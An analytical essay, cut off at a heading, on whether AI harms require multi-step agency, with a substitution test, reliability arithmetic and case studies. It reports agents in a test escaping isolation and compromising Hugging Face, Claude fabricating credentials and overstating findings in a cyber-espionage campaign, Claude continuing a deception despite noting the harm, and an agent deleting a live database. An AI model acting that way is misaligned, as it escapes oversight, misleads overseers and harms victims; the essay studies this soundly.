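# Which AI harms require multi-step agency, and which only look as if they do

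## What multi-step agency is and why it matters for judging harm

Multi-step agency is the ability of an AI system to work towards a goal through a series of actions, choosing each one based on the results of earlier ones. Most systems with this ability now run on a large language model, a program that learns patterns from large amounts of text and writes text in response to requests. On its own, the model writes an answer and stops. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools, such as a web browser or an email account, and running it in a loop.

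AI can do harm with or without multi-step agency. A chat model can forge a convincing letter from a bank in response to one request, while wiping a company's database takes a system that can reach the database. Many cases are harder to place, partly because people use "agent" loosely. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) found in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that developers apply it to everything from systems that answer a single prompt to customer-support systems that work through many steps. A news story about an "AI-run" scam might describe software that picked out victims and answered their replies by itself, or a person who pasted model-written emails into an ordinary mailing program. A substitution test can separate the two by replacing the AI's memory, its ability to keep going or its tools with the cheapest alternative and checking how much of the harm remains.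 The test can show that the harm requires agency, that agency amplifies it, or that it only looks agentic, and the verdict holds only for a stated actor, scale and deadline.

### From a single response to an agent

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) illustrates growing agency with a harmless task, writing a literature review. Someone with a search engine has to type the queries, read the papers, follow up the bibliographies and write the text. A more agentic system can do all of this given only the topic. Suppose a student wants a review on whether street trees cool cities, and has a language model to help.

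In a single response, the model gives one output to one request, carries nothing over to the next request and takes no action. For example, a student asks for an overview and receives a page of text. The page may cite papers that don't exist, but nothing further happens until the student uses the page.

In a conversation, the model gives a series of responses and has access to the earlier exchanges, but it still cannot act outside the chat. For example, a student might object that the model's overview ignores dry climates, paste in three abstracts and get a better draft.

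Repetition is the same kind of single response many times, with no response depending on the result of another. The student now has 400 abstracts and writes a short program that sends each one to the model and asks whether the study measured air temperature. The program could send the abstracts in any order.

An agent is a model run in a loop in which it chooses an action, carries it out with a tool, sees the result and chooses the next action. For example, a student might give an agent a research topic and leave. The agent searches for papers, opens one, sees that it cites an older study with the opposite result, looks up that study, saves notes to a file and stops when the notes cover the topic.

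The amount of work is a poor guide to whether a task involves multi-step agency. The program with 400 abstracts may call the model far more often than the agent does, but its 200th request doesn't depend on its 199th answer. The agent looked for the older study only because it had opened the newer paper.

Whether a model acts as an agent also depends on how it is used. The student could run the searches that a chat model suggests and paste the results back in, and together they would do roughly what the agent does, but more slowly. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe the same setup in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, with software in place of the student. A program repeatedly asks a question-answering system what an agent would do next, carries out the answer and reports the result back to the system.

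Researchers define agents differently. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) require a system to take a high-level goal, break it into parts, act through tools, revise its plan after seeing results and continue until it finishes, with people checking much less often than the system acts. This excludes single exchanges and models that reason at length without acting. Mitchell and colleagues use five levels, based on how far the model's output controls the surrounding program. At the lowest level, the output does not affect what the program does next. At the next three, it determines which branch the program takes, then which tool it runs, then whether the loop continues. At the highest, the model writes and runs new code. Chan and colleagues set no threshold, and instead list four characteristics that increase a system's agency, especially in combination: how little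 instruction it needs on how to do a task, how directly it affects the world without a person intervening, how strongly it acts as if pursuing an objective, and how far ahead it plans. By their account, many factory robots are highly autonomous but have no agency, because they work within the factory and affect only the product.

### State, persistence and tool access

An agent usually combines three distinct features. State is information carried from one step to the next, such as notes, credentials or a record of past attempts. Persistence means continuing towards a goal over time without a person restarting each step. (In computer security, the word also means keeping access to a breached system.) Tool access is the ability to act outside the chat, for example by running code, sending messages or changing files.

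State, tool access and persistence can each exist without the other two. A chat assistant that remembers the student's topic from last week has state, but it runs only when asked a question and can only reply in text. An assistant that saves one summary to a folder on request, then stops and keeps no memory of the task, has only tool access. A scheduled program that shows a model each morning's new abstracts for a year and asks which ones concern trees would have only persistence. It runs without anyone restarting it, but the model retains nothing from previous days and takes no action beyond answering.

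Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, draws a similar distinction for products on the market. How much a system does unprompted depends on its configuration. Voice assistants such as Siri check with the user at most steps, while a coding agent can take many steps from one prompt. How long and complicated a goal a system can pursue depends on its memory and underlying model. What it can do to the world depends on its tools, which Stein divides into perception tools that read data, reasoning tools that analyse it and action tools that change something.

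To see what agents can access, Stein collected 177,436 public tools built for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other software. Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads between November 2024 and February 2026. A download does not prove that an agent ever called the tool, and 90% of downloads were for software-related work. Even so, the shift from reading to acting is large for sixteen months.

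### Describing a harm: who, how and compared with what

*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between hazard, harm and risk, which people often use interchangeably. A hazard is a possible source of harm, harm is the bad outcome itself, and risk accounts for how likely and how severe that outcome would be.

A threat model describes who or what causes a harm, the steps and resources involved, and who is harmed. "AI-enabled fraud" is too vague to be a threat model. "One person with a laptop and no programming skill, trying to deceive fifty pensioners within a month" is much closer, because an analyst can use it to look for the bottleneck, meaning the step that most limits whether or how often the harm happens. A criminal group with its own programmers would have a different bottleneck, so the same AI system might matter a great deal to the lone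 fraudster and hardly at all to the group.

Uplift is how much more harm an actor can do with an AI system than with their best alternative. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue for a closely related measure, marginal risk, which compares the risk of releasing a model with the risk from existing models and non-AI technology. They report that openly released models added little marginal risk for automated detection of software vulnerabilities, but a substantial amount for creating intimate images without consent. A model can therefore be very good at a harmful task and still give little uplift if the actor has other means that work nearly as well.

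AI harms also differ in their causes. Misuse is harm that someone causes on purpose with the help of an AI system. An accident is unintended harm that results from an error by the system or the people who set it up. Misalignment is a mismatch between the goals a system pursues and the goals its developers or users intended.

The division matters because remedies for one cause can fail against another or make it worse. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses similar groups and sorts risks by the kind of remedy that helps. It calls accidents "mistakes" and adds a group for structural risks. Ordinary safety testing is fairly effective against mistakes because no adversary is looking for the gaps. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) point to a conflict between addressing misalignment and preventing misuse. A system that reliably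 serves its users' goals also serves users with harmful goals, and they argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse.

### What depends on the answer

Whether a harm requires agency affects which models to restrict. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and did not fully restore access until 1 July, as Perez (2026) recounts in *The Law of Stop*. Such a withdrawal blocks both single answers and agents, which makes sense if the danger lies in what the model can tell people. If the danger comes only from long unsupervised runs with tools, a government could in principle restrict agentic use and leave the chat version alone. If one answer from a moderately capable model is enough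 to do the harm, restricting only the few most capable models will do little to prevent it.

Multi-step agency also affects what to test. Evaluators can check for harmful answers by asking a model separate questions, but they could hardly have predicted the events of July 2026 that way. In an internal OpenAI test that month, about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and reached the open internet. According to Perez, 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The behaviour grew out of messages between agents, which evaluators can see only in a test that lets agents run.

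The third decision is which safeguards to use. Syed and colleagues note that people can usually check and correct a false statement from a chatbot, whereas an agent with access to a financial account may turn the same error into an action that is hard to reverse. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, propose matching controls to what a system can do by itself, such as run code or make payments, so that low-risk systems face fewer restrictions. Such controls, including limits on tools, help prevent harmful actions by agents, but they don't prevent a harm that is complete once the text exists.

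### Three views of where the danger lies

One group of researchers holds that danger grows mainly with agency. Chan and colleagues argue that systems which need little instruction and act without a person in between are not fully under human control, and that their harms may be slow and widely spread. Their example is a recommendation system trained to maximise long-term engagement, which has an incentive to change what its users want, even though no single recommendation looks important. Measuring this in working products was still an open problem when they wrote. They also insist that calling a system agentic does not reduce the responsibility of the people who build and deploy it.

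Mitchell and colleagues reach the firmer conclusion that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, meaning systems that write and run their own code beyond predefined limits, though they accept systems over which people keep some control. They rated how fourteen values, including accuracy, privacy and safety, fare as people hand over more control, and found that privacy, safety and security got steadily worse. They based these ratings on product claims and earlier research, not a count of actual harms. They also class several risks, including false information, as inherent in the underlying model at every level of autonomy, even where autonomy makes them worse.

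Bengio and colleagues want powerful AI without agency. They divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning the range of actions open to a system. They argue that dangerous agency needs all three, so removing any one would prevent most ways of losing control. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would estimate how probable an answer is, with no lasting goals and no state kept between questions. They concede that someone could still misuse it to design a biological weapon or write tailored propaganda. The case against agency is therefore much stronger for loss of control than for misuse.

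A second view starts from that weakness and holds that much misuse needs only a model that writes or advises. People more often assume this than defend it at length, but there is evidence for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis written with guidance from over 100 experts, describes the use of AI-generated content in scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery as well documented, but cautions that there is still limited data on how common these harms are. It also reports that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models' advice alone would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

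Incident records support the same conclusion. Perez had two language models code reports from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI harms, and resolved their disagreements using rules set in advance. Of the 1,213 incidents that remained after screening, 883 involved non-agentic systems, 210 involved systems assisting a human decision, and 120 involved agentic systems, including self-driving cars and robots. The figures cover accidents and biased decisions as well as misuse, and Perez rates the coding of autonomy among the least reliable parts of the analysis. They also include only incidents reported up to May 2026, and agents were scarce for most of that period. Someone who holds the first view can therefore accept the figures and still argue that past incidents are a poor guide to future ones.

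The third view is that risk belongs to the whole system of people, software and model. Narayanan and Kapoor, its best-known advocates, use the example of phishing, in which deceptive emails get people to open a harmful link or attachment. The email itself may be ordinary, and the malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model never sees. A model could therefore refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write ordinary emails too. They would put most defences at the receiving end, in email scanners and lists of blocked addresses. They argue similarly about disinformation, because a model that stated only truths could still supply accurate summaries for someone else to frame misleadingly.

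Other fields have long thought this way. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) observe that traditional safety engineers assess a system in its context of use, such as the roads and weather a self-driving car will encounter, while researchers working on the most advanced AI models typically study factors beyond any specific application. François and colleagues also report growing recognition that safety is a property of the system at least as much as of the model.

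Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so training a model to refuse to produce them makes sense. They also apply their argument less strongly to accidents than to misuse. O'Keefe (2024), in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, replies that some interventions belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. Agents complicate the phishing example too. A system that builds the fake page, writes the email and reads the replies has much of the context that a system writing only the email lacks, so it has more basis for refusing. An attacker can remove that context by dividing the job among several systems, giving each only an innocent-looking part.

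## How to break a harm into steps and test whether agency is needed

An AI model may matter a great deal to one step of a phishing campaign and not at all to the next, so an analyst has to break the campaign into steps to find out what the AI contributed. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, did this for nine kinds of cyberattack, borrowing from methods used in industries such as nuclear power. They split each attack into steps and estimated how many people would attempt it, how often each would try, how likely an attempt was to succeed, and how much damage a success would do. They made these estimates first for attackers with little or no AI, then for attackers with it.

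That comparison shows what AI adds. To see what agency adds, an analyst needs a third case between the other two. The substitution test supplies it by giving the attacker the same model but only letting them chat with it.

### The procedure

1. Name the actor, the victim, the scale and the deadline. The threat model of the lone fraudster and the fifty pensioners already includes all four. Without a scale and a deadline, a patient person could manage almost anything, and no harm would ever turn out to need an agent.

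2. List the steps. Include everything that must happen between the decision to cause the harm and the harm itself, even steps that involve no AI, such as receiving the money. It helps to write "someone answers the victim's reply" and not "the AI answers the victim's reply", because who does the work is still an open question. It is also a mistake to keep only the steps that look harmful. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHazard*, built 2,653 test tasks in which each step looks legitimate but the sequence does harm. When safety filters read only the first step, the best of them flagged about 4% of the tasks. When they read every step, the best flagged 27%.

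3. For each step, record what feedback and state it needs and who supplies them. Feedback is any result that changes what happens next, such as an error message or a victim's answer. The supplier can be the model, ordinary software, a human operator or the victim. Victims are easy to overlook. An email reply usually has the earlier messages quoted underneath, so the victim may be handing the fraudster exactly the state that the next step needs.

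4. Mark the bottleneck. One way to find it is to imagine each step in turn becoming free and instant, and see which change would increase the harm most. A fraudster who already writes convincing messages but has nowhere to receive stolen money gains little from a better writer.

5. Remove tool access, state and persistence from the AI in turn, each time supplying the cheapest replacement the actor could get. A person can carry out the model's suggestions, a database can hold the notes, and a scheduled program can restart the work. Then estimate the chance of the harm with no AI, with chat only and with an agent.

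6. Give the verdict. A harm requires agency if, even with the replacements, the actor has almost no chance of causing it at the stated scale by the deadline. Agency amplifies a harm if the actor could still cause it, but clearly less often, more slowly or at greater cost. A harm only looks agentic if the replacements leave it about as likely, as large and as cheap as before.

An analyst should remove the features one at a time because a harm may depend on only one of them. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2025) lists unauthorised purchases among the harms of agentic systems. Such a purchase needs a payment tool but may take only a single action, so wiping the system's memory would not prevent it. The analyst should also try removing all three features together, because a human relay who replaces the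 tools will usually also remember what has happened and keep the work going.

The estimates in the fifth step are often rough, since uplift experiments exist for only some harms. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion to the work on cyberattacks, language models stand in for experts and give a lowest, a highest and a best estimate for each step, with instructions to allow for the time people lose to a model's errors. That allowance matters most in the chat-only case, where a person has to find and fix every mistake. Ranges are especially important for quantities such as the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage, because the estimates of the human experts whom Murray and colleagues consulted varied far more for these than for the chance of success.

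The no-AI estimate shows whether the AI matters at all, but it doesn't affect the verdict on whether the harm requires agency.

### A network of dating apps

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an operation the company calls GTG-15001. An app studio based in China used Anthropic's model, Claude, to build more than 20 dating apps and to play most of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked with at least 25,000 people and accounted for about 2.36 million messages. Users had a quota of messages and matches and could buy more with in-app coins.

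At first sight, this is the work of thousands of agents. The table lists the main steps and who supplied what each one needed.

| Step | What it needed | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Build the apps | Working code | The studio, with Claude's help |
| Show users a profile | Pictures and a match feed | An image model and ordinary software |
| Keep a conversation going | A persona, the earlier messages and a new reply | The operator wrote the instructions, Claude wrote the replies, and the victim wrote back |
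| Make the persona seem real | Live video calls and follows on social media | Gig workers, with software that faked likes, visitors and video |
| Watch for suspicion | A record of which users had doubts | Ordinary software |
| Take the money | Quotas, coins and a payment route | Ordinary software and the victim |

The bottleneck was conversation. Software can show profiles or sell coins to any number of users, but each user expects a reply that fits what they have just written, and Claude supplied those replies.

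This was strictly conversation, not agency. Anthropic mentions no tools that the personas could use. Ordinary software can store the earlier messages and send them to the model with each new request, and the user's message prompts the next reply, so the model doesn't need to keep itself going. The operator also supplied the plan, with instructions that took every persona through a fixed sequence of conversational stages. Removing tool access, state and persistence from the model would therefore change very little.

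Without any AI, matching 2.36 million messages in two weeks would take about 176 people working every day, if each wrote two messages a minute for eight hours a day. The studio's gig workers had an easier job, because a weaker model proposed three replies and the worker tapped one. If workers could tap six replies a minute, about 59 of them would be enough. Both speeds are guesses, but on any plausible figures the studio saved a great deal of labour by using a model.

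For a studio that can write its own software and wants to reach 25,000 people in two weeks, then, the harm only looks agentic. The AI gave substantial uplift, but hardly any of it came from agency. Only the first row is uncertain, because Anthropic doesn't say whether Claude wrote the apps in a chat or as a coding agent. An agent may well have saved the studio time, but a studio employs people who can build apps, so agency would at most have amplified that step.

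The case also shows that a model may see little of an operation. According to Anthropic, the instructions read like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and neither the deception nor the payments were visible from inside an exchange. The model did have some clues. It was instructed never to admit that it was automated, and in a small number of sampled exchanges it noted the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character, sometimes after a user had disclosed a serious illness.

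People can replace some of the software in a similar scheme. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency that used both an automated chatbot and manual prompting of ChatGPT to target young men in Indonesia. In the manual part, staff presumably had to give the model each conversation and relay its answer, thereby supplying the state that software supplied in GTG-15001.

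The verdict on GTG-15001 might be different if the model had chosen which users to pursue, looked up their finances and decided when to ask for money. The model would then have needed tools and a record of each victim, and an operator without the model would have had to replace its judgement as well as its writing.

### An invented operation with thirty steps

In some operations, a mistake at one step ruins everything after it. In the following example, whose numbers are all invented, an actor has to complete 30 steps against each target, and each step depends on the result of the one before.

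If every step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of completing n steps is p^n. For 30 steps this gives 0.98^30 ≈ 0.55 and 0.95^30 ≈ 0.21. A drop of three percentage points per step, which might look trivial in a test of single answers, cuts the actor's chance of success by more than half. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to calculate the number of steps at which the chance of success falls to one half, which is ln(0.5)/ln(p), or about 34 steps at 0.98 and 14 at 0.95.

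Suppose the actor is one person with 100 hours and a list of 1,000 targets. There are three ways to go about it:

- With an agent, each step succeeds with probability 0.98. Many copies run at once and get through all 1,000 targets in time, succeeding with about 545.
- With chat only, the person acts as a human relay. People catch some of the model's mistakes, so each step succeeds with probability 0.99 and the whole chain succeeds 74% of the time. But each target takes 2.5 hours, so the relay reaches only 40 targets and succeeds with about 30.
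- With no AI, each step succeeds with probability 0.90 and each target takes ten hours. The person reaches ten targets and has roughly a one-in-three chance of succeeding even once.

The relay is more reliable on any one target, but the agent succeeds on far more targets in total. Whether that difference matters depends on the harm.

| Harm | Chat only | Agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 success in 100 hours | Almost certain | Almost certain | Only looks agentic |
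| 500 successes in 2,000 hours | Almost certain, after about 1,690 hours of work | Almost certain, within 100 hours | Amplified by agency |
| 500 successes in 100 hours | Impossible | Very likely | Requires agency |

The last two rows differ only in the deadline. To succeed 500 times, the relay has to try about 676 targets, which takes 1,690 hours, or 42 weeks at 40 hours a week. Someone with a year to spare can do that. The agent saves them most of a year's work, so agency amplifies the harm. With a deadline of 100 hours, the relay cannot try 500 targets, so the same harm requires agency. Real deadlines can be just as short, for example when a company is about to fix a security flaw or an election is a few days away.

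Removing one feature at a time shows where the agent's advantage comes from. Suppose it keeps its tools and its notes, but a person has to restart it at every step, which takes a minute. Each target now needs half an hour of that person's time, so they get through 200 targets and succeed with about 109. But a short program could do the restarting with almost none of the person's time, bringing the total back to about 545, so the agent's own persistence adds little. A database could replace its memory just as easily. Whether the harm requires agency in this example therefore depends on tool access, which is harder to replace. Each action depends on the last result, so a fixed script would soon go wrong and a person would have to step in.

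### What error recovery does to the formula

The formula p^n holds only if a single failure ends the attempt. Sinha and colleagues state this assumption and treat their result as an illustration, since real models may correct their mistakes. If an agent recovers from a fraction r of its failed steps, its chance of getting through each step rises from p to p + (1 − p)r, and its chance of completing all n steps rises to (p + (1 − p)r)^n.

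Recovery also takes several steps. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a study of models solving mathematics problems, divides it into detecting that a solution is wrong, finding the first wrong step and correcting it. An agent that does each correctly 90% of the time recovers from about 73% of its failures. In the 30-step operation, this raises the chance of success from 0.55 to 0.85 at p = 0.98, and from 0.21 to 0.66 at p = 0.95. The less reliable agent gains more, so a high error rate on single steps is weak evidence that a system can't finish a long task.

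An agent can recover from a failed step because it sees the results of its actions. Someone who sends 1,000 people the same model-written message and never reads the replies learns nothing from the failures. A person who relays messages between the model and the recipients does learn from them, but slowly.

Ordinary software can also supply some of the correction. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had language models solve a version of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, that takes more than a million moves. They called a model separately for each move, and a program passed the disks' positions from one call to the next. For every move, the program kept asking the model until one answer led all the others by a set number of votes, k. If the right answer comes up with probability p and has a single rival,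 it wins the vote with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k). At p = 0.95 and k = 3, this probability is about 0.9999 per step, and a 30-step chain would succeed more than 99% of the time, compared with 21% without voting.

The puzzle suits voting unusually well. The researchers had already divided the task into steps, the models usually got each step right, and a wrong vote did no damage because no step was taken until the votes were counted. A fraudster can use voting to choose what to write to a victim, but voting can't control how the victim reacts. Some failures also end more than one attempt. If a suspicious victim alerts the platform and it closes all of the fraudster's accounts, the fraudster can't reach the other 999 targets either.

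The formula also treats p as constant, and there is evidence against that. Sinha and colleagues asked models to keep a running total over many turns, giving them the plan and every number they needed. They then inserted mistakes into the record of the models' earlier turns. The more mistakes the record contained, the more new ones the models made. Models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect.

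On longer and more varied tasks, it is unclear whether agents become more or less likely to fail as they go on. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, argued that a constant failure rate explained the available data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, fairly well. At a constant rate, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, and the tasks an agent completes half the time should be about three times as long as those it completes 80% of the time. METR's own *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that they are four to six times as long. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, replaced the constant rate with one that falls during a task.

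*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) then showed that curves of success against task length cannot settle the question. Some tasks are easier than others of the same length, and successes on long tasks come mostly from the easy ones, so the failure rate can appear to fall even if it is constant or rising within every task. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. Zhao used them to look for a falling rate and found no clear sign of one in any model, although that result depends on assumptions the data cannot confirm.

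Repeated runs of the same task also tend to end the same way. Zhao cites an analysis in which all the runs of a task had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if they had been independent. This suggests that failures in the invented operation would cluster on certain targets. Suppose the agent never fails a step against half of the targets and succeeds at 0.96 per step against the rest. The average success rate per step is still 0.98, but the agent succeeds with about 647 targets instead of 545, and retrying the failures is less worthwhile because they are all hard cases.

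An analyst should therefore try several values of p before reaching a conclusion. At 0.95 with no recovery, the agent in the example succeeds with about 215 targets in 100 hours, which is seven times the relay's total but well short of 500. The harm would still require agency, but this agent would not be good enough to cause it.

### Common mistakes

Analysts can easily credit a model with work that the surrounding software did. In GTG-15001, the studio's software ran the match feed, faked the visitors and took the payments, but someone could easily summarize the case as "Claude ran a dating scam". The software can also change how a model behaves. When Feng and colleagues tested the model Kimi-K2 in two agent programs, it carried out 25% of the harmful tasks in one and 71% in the other. They attribute such differences to features of the program, including its standing instructions and the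 permissions it grants.

It is also a mistake to treat volume as evidence of agency. The studio's 25,000 conversations, like the student's 400 abstracts, could have taken place in any order, or all at once, without affecting one another, even though a figure like 2.36 million messages suggests a relentless, autonomous system. Order mattered within each conversation, but the victim's replies and a stored history were enough to keep the conversation going.

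An account of a harm can also omit the people who carried out some of the steps. About a quarter of the profiles in the dating apps belonged to real gig workers, who made the live video calls that Claude could not. Leaving them out would make the model look able to pass for human on video. The human operation also usually predates its use of AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the groups it banned were repeatedly adding AI to their existing ways of working rather than building new ones around it. The no-AI case may therefore be a scam that was already making money, and an analyst who assumes that nothing would have happened without the model will overstate the uplift.

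It is just as wrong to ignore the human labour involved. A relay can replace an agent in principle, but in the invented operation this would take 1,690 hours of human work.

### Whether necessity depends on the actor

A critic could object that the test measures the actor rather than the harm. In the invented operation, 17 human relays working in parallel would reach 500 successes in 100 hours without an agent. A criminal gang might find 17 people, but a lone fraudster probably couldn't, so the same harm would require agency for the fraudster and not for the gang. Taken further, the objection is that no harm requires agency, because a large enough staff could replace almost any agent.

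Every verdict has to specify an actor, which also makes it more useful to people who design safeguards, since they usually have particular attackers in mind. Murray and colleagues use a five-level scale, from amateurs to the highest-priority operations of the most capable institutions. Across their nine models, they found no consistent tendency for AI to help weaker attackers more than stronger ones, or the reverse. A single verdict for all attackers would hide the differences between them.

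The second part goes too far, because a replacement counts only if the actor could get it before the deadline. Someone who wants 17 accomplices has to find, pay and trust them, and any one of them might go to the police. If the lone fraudster can't assemble such a group within 100 hours, the fact that one could exist in theory doesn't change what the fraudster can do.

This still leaves room for abuse, because an analyst can often reach a preferred verdict by choosing a convenient actor. Running the test for at least two actors, such as a lone novice and an organised group, makes that harder. It can also show that a verdict depends on the actor chosen. A studio with its own programmers wouldn't need an agent to build the apps in GTG-15001, so for that studio the harm only looks agentic. A person who can't program would need some other way to build them, and a coding agent might be the only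 one they could afford.

A verdict about one actor also doesn't account for the number of actors. An agent might only save an established gang some wages while allowing thousands of other people to attempt the same crime for the first time. Murray and colleagues count the number of attackers as a separate factor for this reason. In their models, the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, their chance of success and the damage they do all contributed to the added risk, and no single factor dominated. An analyst who has reached "amplified" for the gang should therefore repeat the test for the newcomers and estimate how many there would be.

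## How to read incident reports for what the AI actually did

To run the substitution test on a harm that has already happened, an analyst needs to know whether a person or the AI carried out each step. Most of that information comes from incident reports, which are usually written for other purposes, such as warning a company's customers or producing a headline. The phrase "AI-run attack" can therefore mean anything from a model writing one script to an agent breaking into a network overnight.

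Incident reports also commonly contain plain mistakes. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, used AI agents to check 253 records of agent incidents against the most detailed source they could open for each, such as a company's own investigation. The agents confirmed 168 records and corrected 76, usually in a number, a date or the name of a model. Seven remained unconfirmed, and two contradicted their sources. In one of these, a headline said an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's investigation attributed the deletion to human error.

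### A procedure for coding a report

Coding a report means labelling its contents by fixed rules, so that another person can repeat the work and compare results.

1. Separate the observed actions from the author's summary. "The model tested a stolen password" is an action, while "the attack was largely autonomous" is a conclusion. Copy out the sentence that supports each action. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), an analysis of 1,901 AI incidents, likewise demands a supporting quotation for every label.

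2. Assign each action to a human, to ordinary software or to the model. If the report doesn't make this clear, write "unknown". *Deviant Machines* (2026), which codes 18 incidents action by action, follows the same rule when it records how people judged an agent's behaviour: without an explicit statement, the judgement is unknown.

3. Grade the evidence for each action. Logs, recovered prompts and recordings are strong evidence. An inference from the style of some code is weaker, and an attacker's boast is weaker still. The grade should apply to the action and not to the whole incident, because there may be proof that an attacker used a model but only a guess about how much the model did.

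4. Ask what would have happened without AI, and then with chat only. Reports seldom cover either case, so the analyst usually has to estimate both.

5. Have a second person code the report without seeing the first person's labels, and compare the two sets before any discussion.

The two coders compared in the last step can agree often by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It equals (a − c)/(1 − c), where a is the share of cases on which the coders agree and c is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two people each label 90 of 100 incidents "assisted a human" and 10 "autonomous", and they agree on 90 incidents. They would agree on about 82 by chance, so kappa is only 0.44.

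Coders tend to agree less about how a harm happened than about who was involved or what the harm was. Wang and colleagues had two AI models label each incident, and agreement (kappa) was 0.88 on the type of attacker, if any, but 0.65 on whether a decision by the agent caused the harm. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, human coders reached acceptable agreement on the kind of harm but only moderate agreement on how the system had failed. Perez also found autonomy hard to code. If two careful people disagree about whether the model or the software performed a step, the analyst should run the substitution test both ways and see whether the verdict changes.

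Researchers can sometimes check a report's explanation of an accident by experiment. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database, and the report attributed this to a set-up in which development work and the live site shared that database. Wang and colleagues rebuilt the situation offline in two versions, one with a shared database and one with a temporary database for tests. Current models wiped the live records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 sessions with the temporary one. This supports the reported cause, but it doesn't show whether the harm required agency, because the experiment didn't vary the agent.

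### The espionage campaign GTG-1002

The best-known report of an AI-run attack is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In September 2025, the company detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to try to break into roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsors it. The company confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions and concluded that the AI had done 80 to 90% of the tactical work independently.

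Anthropic inferred that percentage from the pace, volume and pattern of requests to Claude, and published no list of tasks from which a reader could recalculate it. At the peak, Claude received thousands of requests, often several per second, which is far too fast for someone typing. But speed and volume are evidence only of automation. The better evidence of agency is Anthropic's description of the work, in which Claude found a weakness, wrote code to exploit it, and continued based on the result.

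The table assigns the main steps based on Anthropic's report and an interview with Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*.

| Step | Who did it | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Choose targets | People | An operator entered each target |
| Build the attack framework | People | Klein called this the hardest part of the system |
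| Track progress and start the next phase | Software, perhaps with Claude | Anthropic's account is ambiguous |
| Map networks and find weaknesses | Claude | It used existing security tools |
| Approve a break-in | People | 2 to 10 minutes of an operator's time, partway through a sequence that took Claude 1 to 4 hours in all |
| Test stolen credentials and move through the network | Claude | People authorised the use of credentials |
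| Extract and sort data | Claude | People made the final decision on what to take |
| Check Claude's findings | People | Some findings were exaggerated or false |

The third row matters most for the substitution test. Anthropic says the framework's own logic tracked the attack and moved it from phase to phase, which would mean ordinary software supplied much of the state and persistence. Elsewhere, Anthropic says Claude maintained context over several days, and Claude also wrote the files that recorded progress, so two coders could reasonably assign this step differently.

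The last row also makes the percentage harder to interpret. Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made up data, such as by reporting credentials that didn't work or presenting public information as a discovery. Anthropic writes that the attackers had to validate every result carefully, and calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. A step that looks like the model's work may therefore include human checking that the model's logs don't show.

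The human share of the work depends heavily on the unit used to measure it. In its shorter summary of the case, Anthropic estimates that people made four to six critical decisions per campaign. In the full report's two worked examples, the operator accounts for between about 1% and 14% of the working time. Yet people made every decision to escalate that Anthropic lists, from the first break-in to the final choice of data.

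Anthropic also varied what the percentage measured. It is a share of "tactical work" in the full report and of "the campaign" in the summary. IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing* describes testimony in which an Anthropic manager applied it to the human tasks an effective attack needs. Building the framework is part of the campaign, but it's doubtful whether it counts as tactical work.

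### Doubts from outside Anthropic

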